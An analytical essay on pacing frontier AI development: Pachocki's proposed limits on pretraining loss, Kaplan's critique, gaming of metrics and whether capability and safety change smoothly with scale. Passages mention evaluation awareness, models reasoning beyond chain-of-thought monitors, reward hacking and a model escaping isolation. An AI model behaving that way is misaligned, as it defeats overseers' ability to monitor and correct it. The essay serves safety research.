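Anyone can check whether a developer follows a rule based on calendar time, such as one major release every two months. But such a rule limits the size of each step only if progress is steady. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company made more than eight months' worth of normal progress in two. A two-month rule would have allowed that step, even though it was more than four times the usual size.

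A step could be measured on a capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The index measures the finished model, so it reflects gains from every phase of training. The drawback for safe exploration is that the developer learns the score only after taking the step.

The units are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval is about 18 points wide, which is more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI says the frontier has advanced since the first reasoning models appeared. It is also unclear whether 10 points mean the same at 130 as at 180, because the spacing depends on the statistical model behind the index, much as it does with IQ. A composite score could also rise only slightly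 while one dangerous ability, such as hacking, improves a great deal.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

A developer calculates pretraining loss by giving the base model text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is that probability. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity.

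Pachocki sees modern AI as mostly a set of ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to 机器之心's summary of the case for using loss, loss captures a broad range of ability in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier phase. That last property would matter most for safe exploration, because it provides a reading partway through the trial.

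According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's codebase, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an OpenAI model unreleased as of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out. The industry would then set further limits the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, which also predicts "further transformative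 capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki says he doesn't know what these will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. Over the same range, he also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to become less effective and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them.

OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.032 above the upper end of that window. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain calculate for 2026, a gain of that size would take about two and a half months.

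SafeOpt makes the length of a step depend on the safety margin. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer could take the next step after improving its means of measurement, without calculating a margin. The developer wouldn't need an explicit Lipschitz constant L, but it would still have to extrapolate from earlier models to set each limit short of the point where danger begins.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised with the proposal, then adds others. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to evaluations a developer could act on, and they leave out progress made after pretraining. The fourth difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, since some text is unpredictable even in principle. Close to that limit, a tiny fall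 in loss might bring a large gain in ability.

On the second difficulty, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes this remark and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out text.

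### Kaplan's figures and what they do to L

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 reports these values:

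| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises 22 points while the loss falls by 0.002, or 11,000 points per unit of loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rises 10 points while the loss falls by 0.028, or about 360 points per unit. Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 22,000, but even the lowest value is about 20 times the second figure. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rises 15.5 points with no visible change in loss, so the slope there may have no useful upper limit.

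These are slopes of capability, while L limits the slope of safety. But if a more capable model is more dangerous with the same safeguards, a sudden rise in capability is also a sudden fall in safety, and L has to be large enough to allow for that fall.

A developer that compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and assumed that the score could rise by at most 360 points per unit of loss would have expected o3 to score no more than 127.7. With a limit of 11,000 points instead, it would have had to allow for a rise of 308 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's own version of the index, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out more than three and a half years apart, differ by only 35 points. With the limit of 11,000, a developer willing to risk a rise of 22 points at a time could reduce its loss by only 0.002 per step. OpenAI would need 16 steps to get from its unreleased model to the top of Pachocki's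 window, and a change like the one from GPT-4o to o1 could still happen at any of them.

A limit on loss could stop a weaker model and allow a stronger one. If developers had agreed in 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A safe explorer needs an upper bound on capability, but according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

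Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. More recently, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the strongest model in use inside Anthropic, the loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose 6.9 points. The second step is six times as large as the first in loss, but only about one and a half times as large on the index.

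The measures also show different amounts of progress over longer periods. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Epoch AI's index rose 26 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Gaming and tokenizers

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without harming its product. It might change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse model or deliberately misreport the result, which auditors could detect more easily.

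Loss can change while accuracy stays the same, because loss also depends on the model's confidence. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 80 per cent and another gives it 60 per cent, both may pick it, but their losses are 0.22 and 0.51. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

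Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, give the deliberately absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick. They suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would somewhat change what the model's loss measures.

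Even an honest comparison of loss per token can mislead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p adds up to 120 over the whole passage for each. If the first company's tokenizer (the program that splits up the text) produces 120 tokens, its model's loss is 1.0 per token. If the second company's produces 160, its model's loss is 0.75. A fixed limit on loss per token would therefore stop the second company sooner.

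Several OpenAI researchers quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference in this example. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a good-faith proposal should not leave rivals to explain why it needs adjusting. The companies also use different test texts, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset. The tokenizer problem can also arise within one company. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether its published curve corrects for that.

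### Where a limit on loss would push developers

The third drawback is that if pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could apply it very heavily to small, cheap base models, or move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning phase, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks this shift could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase high scores in ways nobody intended.

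Kaplan supports the claim that strong base models are safer with misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. From the weakest model to the strongest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. Four models from one company are also too few to establish that strong base models are safer.

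*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), however, finds that models with a lower pretraining loss can reliably do more without writing out their reasoning. This weakens the monitors companies now rely on. If so, loss tracks one part of safety fairly directly, even though it misses much of capability, which strengthens Pachocki's case for tying limits to progress in monitoring. Kaplan accepts that the effect exists, but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining alone and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted.

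Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- a capability index for the finished model
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models the public cannot use.

In safe exploration terms, Kaplan wants a distance with several components. A simple version would be d = |change in loss|/a + |change in index|/b. If a is 0.01 and b is 5, the step from GPT-4o to o3 is 0.2 + 4.4 = 4.6 long, and the step to GPT-4.5 is 2.8 + 2 = 4.8 long. The two models are now about equally far from GPT-4o, and a finite L could cover both steps. But a poor choice of a and b could make a dangerous step look short. A developer also can't include the index before training the model unless it can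 forecast the score.

### Overhang

A cap on one coordinate lets the others keep changing. Under a limit on loss, as under Anthropic's training delay, research on pretraining methods would continue, and the next run could use all of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also raised this problem.

For example, suppose a limit holds a company at 0.73 for six months while its research continues to produce improvements worth 0.156 a year. By the end it will have accumulated 0.078, so its next model could reach about 0.65. That is below all of Pachocki's window, whereas a company taking two ordinary steps might have stopped to test at 0.69. Research might slow without stronger models to help with it, which would make the overhang smaller. A second limit at 0.70 would also prevent the large step as long as everyone obeyed it. But any company that broke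 the agreement could take that step in a single run, and so could a rival that had stolen the methods.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that this makes it a mistake to pace AI by restricting which models companies may create. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doesn't expect anyone to find out soon. This second objection applies to the milestones as much as to the choice of coordinate. Like Lifland, he would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research or, failing that, make them wait before using new models.

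A cap on research computation requires another unit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of computation count as improving capabilities. They prefer a definition that includes doubtful cases but not everything an AI company does. Counting everything would be simplest, but the company could not then use the rest of its computers for safety work. They include doubtful cases because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't.

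A cap on research computation would also create an overhang because, as Larsen and colleagues point out, a company could switch its computers back to capability research once the cap ended. Similarly, a company that has to wait before using its models will have stronger ones ready when the wait ends. Larsen and colleagues expect Pachocki's limit to create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capability, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining. However, they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

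They support the limit anyway. A delay that leads to a later burst of progress is harmful only if the burst does more damage than the extra time prevents, and the burst may never come if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, after which the companies could tighten the standard. An incomplete limit could make other limits easier to agree on, though it might instead crowd them out. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. They would favour the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

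## Do AI capabilities and safety change smoothly with scale?

Google DeepMind's safety plans rest on the explicit assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, calls this approximate continuity. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Research effort would then also rise quickly, so capability could stay on its usual curve when plotted against these inputs.

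Like the Lipschitz condition, approximate continuity lets an explorer draw conclusions about options it hasn't tried. If it holds, a developer can discover flaws in its methods gradually as models improve, and it only has to prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale could bring. But the assumption contains no number, so it can't tell a developer how long a step may be. Shah and colleagues instead describe the jumps they could tolerate:

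- **Not too large.** No model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. They think partial success is less dangerous, because the gravest harms depend on carrying out complex plans.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough that developers can afford to deal with each one.
- **Not too general.** A jump affects one narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses still hold it back.

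The limit on size is less reassuring when failed attempts have little consequence. A model that succeeds at an attack half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Shah and colleagues add that safety margins must be wider when progress is less predictable, and that at some point the margins needed would be too wide to be practical. They defend the assumption with four claims: large jumps are rare in the history of technology, general AI capabilities have not jumped so far, dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may be artefacts of measurement, and no specific argument for a future jump is convincing.

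### History and broad benchmarks

When thousands of people work on improving something, they divide the problem into parts. If progress needs all the parts, the others soon limit the gains from a breakthrough in one. If the parts can replace each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions, which varies less than any one of them. Shah and colleagues check this reasoning against a 2021 study in which Grace and colleagues searched history for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several cases in which a measure suddenly gained more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate. Given how widely she had searched, Grace judged the base rate for such a jump in AI to be fairly low. She was also unconvinced by the arguments that AI differs from other technologies, though she did not rule them out.

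A low base rate makes a jump unlikely at any given step, whereas a valid Lipschitz constant rules it out. A developer that relies on the base rate adds to its total risk with every step, and Grace's cases suggest that a jump could be enormous.

Shah and colleagues cite more direct evidence from AI itself, in three 2024 studies that each combine results from many tests. Owen extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation and was wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the computation the model required. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight benchmark scores, and that the most important factor rose smoothly with computation over a 100,000-fold range.

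These results support continuity in general ability, but an error of 20 points is large for a safe explorer. A developer with a warning level of 60 per cent might predict that a model trained with ten times as much computation will score 45 per cent, only for it to score 65.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models did no better than chance on a task up to a certain scale, then did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among the reported cases.

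A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, most of the apparent cases used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

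| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task is scored as correct only if every step is right, steady improvement in the steps leaves the score near zero for a long time and then raises it sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, such as the number of edits needed to correct an answer, performance changed more smoothly and predictably with scale.

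This explains the jump, but a safe explorer still has to allow for it. If an agent completes each of n steps with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ, which has a slope of n·pⁿ⁻¹. That slope approaches n as p approaches 1, so if L limits how fast success on each step can change, the limit for the whole task may be as high as nL. The problem gets worse as developers build agents for longer tasks. Improving each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises success on a 100-step task from almost nothing to 37 per cent. Partial credit would be a poor measure of danger, because an intruder who completes nine steps out of ten may achieve nothing. Shah and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say we often care about the nonlinear measure, and that researchers may identify the smooth one only after they have seen the ability emerge.

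Another explanation for the apparent jumps is that researchers tested too few models. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues re-examined abilities that Wei's group had called emergent and predicted them accurately. However, a developer also sees its own progress through a small number of models. If it crosses a steep rise in one step, it won't see the gradual change that models in between would have shown.

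Shah and colleagues report that most emergent jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points, and that only a few go from chance to above 90 per cent. They give two examples of these larger jumps, GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because it was difficult for language models. Training computation increased roughly tenfold or more in both cases, and Osogami's illustration also uses a tenfold step. With smaller steps, researchers might have seen either ability while it was still weak.

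The choice of metric may not explain every sudden jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous metrics. Performance on a task stayed poor until the model's loss fell below a particular value, then improved steadily. The review also describes an analysis of 34 small transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, all those with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Because this change happened during training, a developer that tested only finished models would not anticipate it.

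### Predicting performance on a single task

Gadre's accurate prediction was for an average over 17 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same project and examined all 46 of its tasks individually. In the best case, performance y follows a simple curve such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. A developer can extend a curve like this to larger models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved this predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then broke through.

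The result means that a smooth average can hide irregular progress on individual tasks. A developer worried about a particular ability, such as finding security flaws, therefore can't assume that it will improve as smoothly as the average. The result does not mean that most tasks involve a breakthrough, which is the only kind of jump that would cause a safe exploration algorithm to fail.

The shape of a curve can also depend on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction with scale in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, researchers in one project found no trend because their models covered too narrow a range of loss, while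 those in the other covered a wider range and found one. A developer whose recent models have similar losses could wrongly conclude that an ability no longer changed with scale.

The text used to measure loss also matters. On one task, switching from ordinary web text to computer code reversed which set of training data appeared to produce the better models. OpenAI measured all its published losses on its own codebase, so the relationship between loss and capability could look different on other text.

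Models with equal loss may perform differently. Lourie and colleagues note that base models with the same loss usually do about equally well, whatever their size. But *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that open models with the same loss on a task's validation text can perform differently on the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a more extreme case in machine translation, where loss can keep falling while standard scores for translation quality get worse.

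One reason may be that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts task performance from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed the usual curves based on average loss by 44 per cent. Some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found may therefore come from relying on average loss, but knowing this is of little help to developers until they know which tokens matter for a dangerous ability.

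### Is pretraining loss smooth?

Plotted against computation, loss is the smoothest quantity in the field. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 study, led by the same Jared Kaplan who is now at Anthropic, in which loss followed a smooth power law over six orders of magnitude. In a simple version,

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training computation, E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and A and α are positive constants. Shah and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that rate stays constant and nothing else changes, the gap between loss and E shrinks by the same fraction each year. The yearly fall in loss should therefore get smaller.

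Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the fitting method. METR puts it at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

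The change would contradict approximate continuity only if the inputs had not changed to match. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release dates, so it does not show whether the inputs changed. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same figures plotted against training computation. That would be a better test, although it would still leave out research effort and data.

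gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits approximate continuity. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated in the meantime, and used its spare computers for a series of larger runs. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others must beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

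If gw is right, the acceleration came from the release of an overhang. The inputs rose suddenly, so the smooth relationship between inputs and loss may still have held. Anyone watching only the loss would have seen four years of slow change and no sign of the coming acceleration.

The acceleration may also be partly specific to OpenAI, or partly due to the small test set and possible change of tokenizer mentioned earlier. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had been falling all along.

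### Is capability smooth?

The record score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a broad index, has risen in small steps. From Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it rose from 144.6 to 158.6 in eight steps, none larger than 2.8 points. The uncertainty intervals for individual models are about 3 to 6 points wide, which is wider than any of these steps.

However, Google and OpenAI both set these records, and a record that passes between companies can advance in smaller steps than either company takes. In Kaplan's figures, the steps within a single company were larger, at 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and 6.9 points from Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's strongest internal model. A developer can look up a rival's benchmark scores but can't examine the rival's unreleased models or internal safety records, so in the respects that matter most for safety, the developer's steps may be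 closer to 7 or 15 points than to 3.

The smooth index is puzzling given the sudden change in OpenAI's loss. In a note published on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers observe that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. They had reason to expect one, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. They tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of long outputs has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

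On this account, the index may have stayed smooth because one source of progress took over from another. Better use of long outputs would explain the gains made while loss was flat, and better pretraining would explain more of the gains since. This balance may not continue, and if both sources sped up together, the index could also depart from its smooth trend.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much AI capability improves without a fall in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rises 52 per cent as fast as the frontier for such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

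Capability trends have also had breaks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that progress on Epoch AI's index became about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for that change, and Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Epoch AI also found the 2024 acceleration on other measures, but not on one built from the WeirdML V2 test, where a single straight line fitted best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has focused on.

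Anthropic's later acceleration has more than one possible explanation. METR estimates that the company's progress on its own version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain by helping with research, but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have shifted to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay suspects a substantial one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

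A faster rate of progress over time is compatible with a fixed Lipschitz constant if the developer tests models more often or takes the same steps in less time. But a jump between two consecutive models leaves a safe explorer no intermediate model to test. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change of slope, but dprkay finds that a jump combined with a change of slope fits the data quite well.

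*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's trend in task length, known as the time horizon, to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters mainly need the rate of change, but an explorer also needs to know how close the current model is to the threshold.

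Even where the line on this chart is straight, equal steps along it may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily for longer tasks. A small improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement. Some apparent jumps in the horizon may therefore reflect the choice of tasks.

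The measurements may become less reliable as models get stronger. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), concludes that public models are rapidly getting better at skills useful for AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### Is safety smooth?

A Lipschitz condition for safe exploration has to apply to safety, but most research on scaling measures what models can do. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured capability and safety separately in 23 language models that planned actions for a robot. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, whereas putting it in a drawer and closing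 the drawer is safe. The instructions don't tell the model which actions are dangerous, and a program checks every plan against fixed rules.

The full benchmark has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison used 1,044 of the harder ones. A plan is feasible if it would achieve the goal. The study measures safety awareness as "safety intention", the share of tasks on which the model avoids danger, whether or not its plan would work. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plans that are both feasible and safe is close to the share that are feasible multiplied by safety intention. This rule explained 99 per cent of the variation between models.

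The table compares two Llama models, the larger of which has 135 times as many parameters. The last two rows are estimates from the product rule.

| Share of tasks | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible plan | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Safety intention | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Feasible and safe plan | about 0.2% | about 27% |
| Feasible but dangerous plan | about 0.3% | about 25% |

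Whether the larger model is safer depends on the safety function. It avoids danger somewhat more often and completes far more tasks safely. But if plans that don't work do no harm, it would also cause harm on about 25 per cent of tasks, compared with 0.3 per cent for the smaller model. Like the early models in OpenAI's seed set, the smaller model is safe because it is too weak to do much.

Across 18 open-source models, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and safety intention by only 4.5 points. This gentle slope does not show that L is small, because these are averages across models from different families, and individual models can depart from them. Turning on the reasoning mode in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised the share of feasible plans by 47.8 points and the share of plans that were both feasible and safe by 37.4 points. The share of feasible but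 dangerous plans therefore rose by 10.4 points with no change in the number of parameters. The distance between the two versions is zero on a scale based on model size, so no finite L could bound that change.

Three proprietary reasoning models broke the pattern in the other direction, with safety intention between 71 and 81 per cent. Other proprietary models, and open models with reasoning, stayed below 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the best results require both proprietary training methods and reasoning, but they consider three models too few to be sure. If they are right, safety in these tasks depends less on scale than on how developers train their models. Developers who know which methods work would benefit, but the trend across earlier models would be a poor guide to the next one.

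The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a feasible plan on only 0.4 per cent of the harder tasks, but its plans were dangerous on more than 28 per cent. Once nearly every plan is feasible, better planning can make few more of them safe, so the model has to get better at avoiding danger.

Safety also depended on the surroundings. When models had between 2 and 64 additional actions that were irrelevant to the task, the share of feasible and safe plans fell by 37.9 per cent. A robot that passed its tests in a simple kitchen might perform worse in a cluttered one.

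The study concerns household-scale dangers, and its results may not carry over to the catastrophic risks that frontier developers worry about. Kaplan's audits of four Claude models, for example, found less misalignment in the stronger ones. The study and the audits both measure models' behaviour under given conditions, but safety can also change because a protection fails. Models' hacking ability might improve gradually for years while isolation holds, until one model escapes and the safety function falls sharply, even though capability has risen smoothly.

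### The sceptics' case

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This casts doubt on the practical value of a smooth curve. A developer could know exactly how low its next model's loss will be and still not know whether the model will be able to design a pathogen or escape from isolation. Pachocki's forecast has the same limitation, because he predicted transformative capabilities without naming them. Results on past benchmarks only partly solve this problem, because researchers wrote those benchmarks to test abilities they already had in mind.

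Yudkowsky has also long argued that the search for better AI designs could lead to extremely rapid progress. Shah and colleagues agree that the five factors he named in 2008 (cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns) will all play a significant role, and that feedback loops could drastically accelerate progress. They still expect progress to be continuous with respect to inputs, for the same reasons that jumps are rare in other technologies. They find threshold effects the most persuasive argument against continuity. For example, writing out a chain of reasoning helps only models above a certain size. But they point out that the benefit grows smoothly above that size, and that jumps are still rare in other technologies that have thresholds.

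Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jump. If AI systems do most of the research, the research effort behind a new model could multiply within weeks. The new model might then be far stronger than its predecessor and still lie on the curve that approximate continuity predicts, so Shah and colleagues would not count it as a discontinuity. They expect AI to help with safety work too, so that effort on preparation rises along with effort on capabilities. Approximate continuity alone doesn't ensure this, because a company could use the extra labour mainly to build the next model.

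The assumption is also hard to test while developers keep their inputs secret. Research effort has no standard unit, and critics can't show that a model improved more than its inputs would explain unless they know those inputs. gw, for example, reconciles OpenAI's loss with continuity by inferring a sudden increase in inputs that outsiders can't measure.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities could jump without a new model, if someone finds a better way to use an existing one. Many academic studies of emergence vary the size of the model but keep the prompts and tools around it fixed, so they may miss such jumps. When a company introduces a new method, it does so deliberately and can test the model with it first. But if outsiders discover a method that works through ordinary customer access, users everywhere could suddenly gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

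## What does a sudden jump do to a safety guarantee?

In the earlier worked example, safety was f(x) = 1 − 0.25x and the threshold was 0. An explorer using L = 0.5 approached the unsafe region beyond x = 4 without entering it. Now suppose f follows the same line up to x = 2.5 and then falls to −1. The explorer moves from 0 to 2, as before, and measures 0.5. Dividing this margin by L gives a step of 1, so the explorer certifies everything up to 3. It then tries 3, where the true safety is −1.

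Shorter steps don't prevent this. An explorer that moves only 0.25 at a time reaches 2.5 and measures 0.375, which would certify options as far as 3.25. It moves only to 2.75 but still crosses the same cliff. It had many more readings than the long-step explorer, but they all lay on a straight line with half the slope that L allows, so none of them showed that a cliff was ahead.

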